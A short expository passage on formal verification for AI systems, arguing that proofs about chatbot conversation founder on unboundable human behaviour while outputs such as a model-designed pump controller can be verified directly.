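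A proof doesn't need an exact world model, however. Like a relaxation of a network, the model can include things that could not happen, as long as it includes everything that could. This works for aircraft because limits on speed and turning rate confine them to a fairly small area over the next few seconds. People's behavior is much harder to bound. A model that included every way a reader might respond to a paragraph would include harmful responses to almost any paragraph, so the proof would fail for nearly everything the chatbot could write. A narrower model would let the proof succeed, but only by assuming how people behave. Dickson's objection is therefore strongest for conversation and advice, and much weaker for tasks in which a few measurable quantities determine what counts as harm.

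For those tasks, an engineer can verify what the general-purpose model produces instead of the model itself. If a language model designs a pump controller, the input region can consist of pressures and flow rates, and the forbidden outputs can be valve settings that would burst a pipe. The verifier analyses the small controller and needs no information about the model that designed it.
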